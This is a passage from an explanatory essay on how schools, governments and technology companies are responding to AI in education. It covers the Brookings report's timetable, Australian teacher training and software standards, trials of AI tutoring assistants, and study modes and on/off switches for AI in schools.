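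The same teacher thinks the timetable is far too slow. The report calls on everyone involved to advance at least one recommendation over the next three years. A student who was thirteen when it came out would be sixteen by then, with much of secondary school over. The request also fits poorly with the report's warning, quoted in AVID Open Access' *Brookings AI Study, Part IV*, that "we must act with urgency". The March brief is slightly more demanding and asks people to choose at least one recommendation "and preferably several".

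The authors have a reasonable case for leaving the choice open. They were writing for many countries, and a decision that belongs to a school in one may belong to a ministry in another. For example, schools without science laboratories may need phones for lessons, while richer schools can ban them all day. The authors also meant to start a conversation, and they ask people to commit substantial time and money to whatever they choose.

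This explains why the report doesn't offer one plan for everybody, but not why it doesn't rank its recommendations for each group. It could have recommended that schools begin by deciding which work students must do without AI, since that requires no new software or law, and left the rest to local judgement.

### What schools, governments and companies have done

Some American school districts have become more cautious. In January 2026, Winthrop told Vilcarino about a superintendent in Connecticut whose motto was "go slow to go fast", and another in Pennsylvania who was resisting AI and returning to primary sources. Many school systems also restrict phones, some for the whole school day. These restrictions were mostly a response to distraction, but they also keep students from using chatbots on their phones during school hours. They don't affect chatbot use for homework.

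Writing an AI policy may not reduce AI use. The Brookings brief cites studies in which teachers and students were more likely to use AI if their school or university had a policy on it. This may be because schools that are keen on AI are more likely to write one.

Governments have focused on teachers and standards. New South Wales, which has Australia's largest public school system, trains teachers to prompt AI for lesson plans that give students a lot of guidance at first and then gradually withdraw it, according to Loble's article for Education International. Australia's education ministers have also commissioned national standards for educational software. Lodge and Loble wanted schools to adopt the draft standards for AI tools faster.

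Lodge and Loble think AI may be safest in the hands of teachers. They cite a randomised trial in which an AI assistant gave human tutors suggestions during lessons on how to help a student. More students passed, and those with weaker tutors gained most. But in the later trial with 193 Turkish teachers, an AI assistant lowered exam scores among the weaker teachers' students. Walker and colleagues suggest that the tools may have required different levels of expertise. A tutor can quickly judge a suggested question, but it takes a good teacher to see what is wrong with a complete worksheet.

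Technology companies have mostly responded with study modes. Google has made its version, Guided Learning, free for students. The best evidence for it is the gain in Sierra Leone, but that gain came from maths lessons at school and is weak evidence of how it would help a student alone at home.

Microsoft researchers recommend stronger measures. In *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, Walker and Vorvoreanu (2025) advise limiting copy-and-paste, prompting students to think critically and helping them avoid overestimating how much they have learned. They add that students still need a teacher's guidance. If copy-and-paste were limited, Owen would have to retype his essay, but he could do that without thinking about *Macbeth*.

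Google also plans to give schools an "on/off" switch for AI, according to Education Week, and schools will soon have to decide how to set it. There is no evidence yet on how the switch will affect learning. It should make it easier for teachers to have students write essays on school laptops without AI. It presumably won't apply to students' personal accounts, so Owen could still open ChatGPT on his phone at home.
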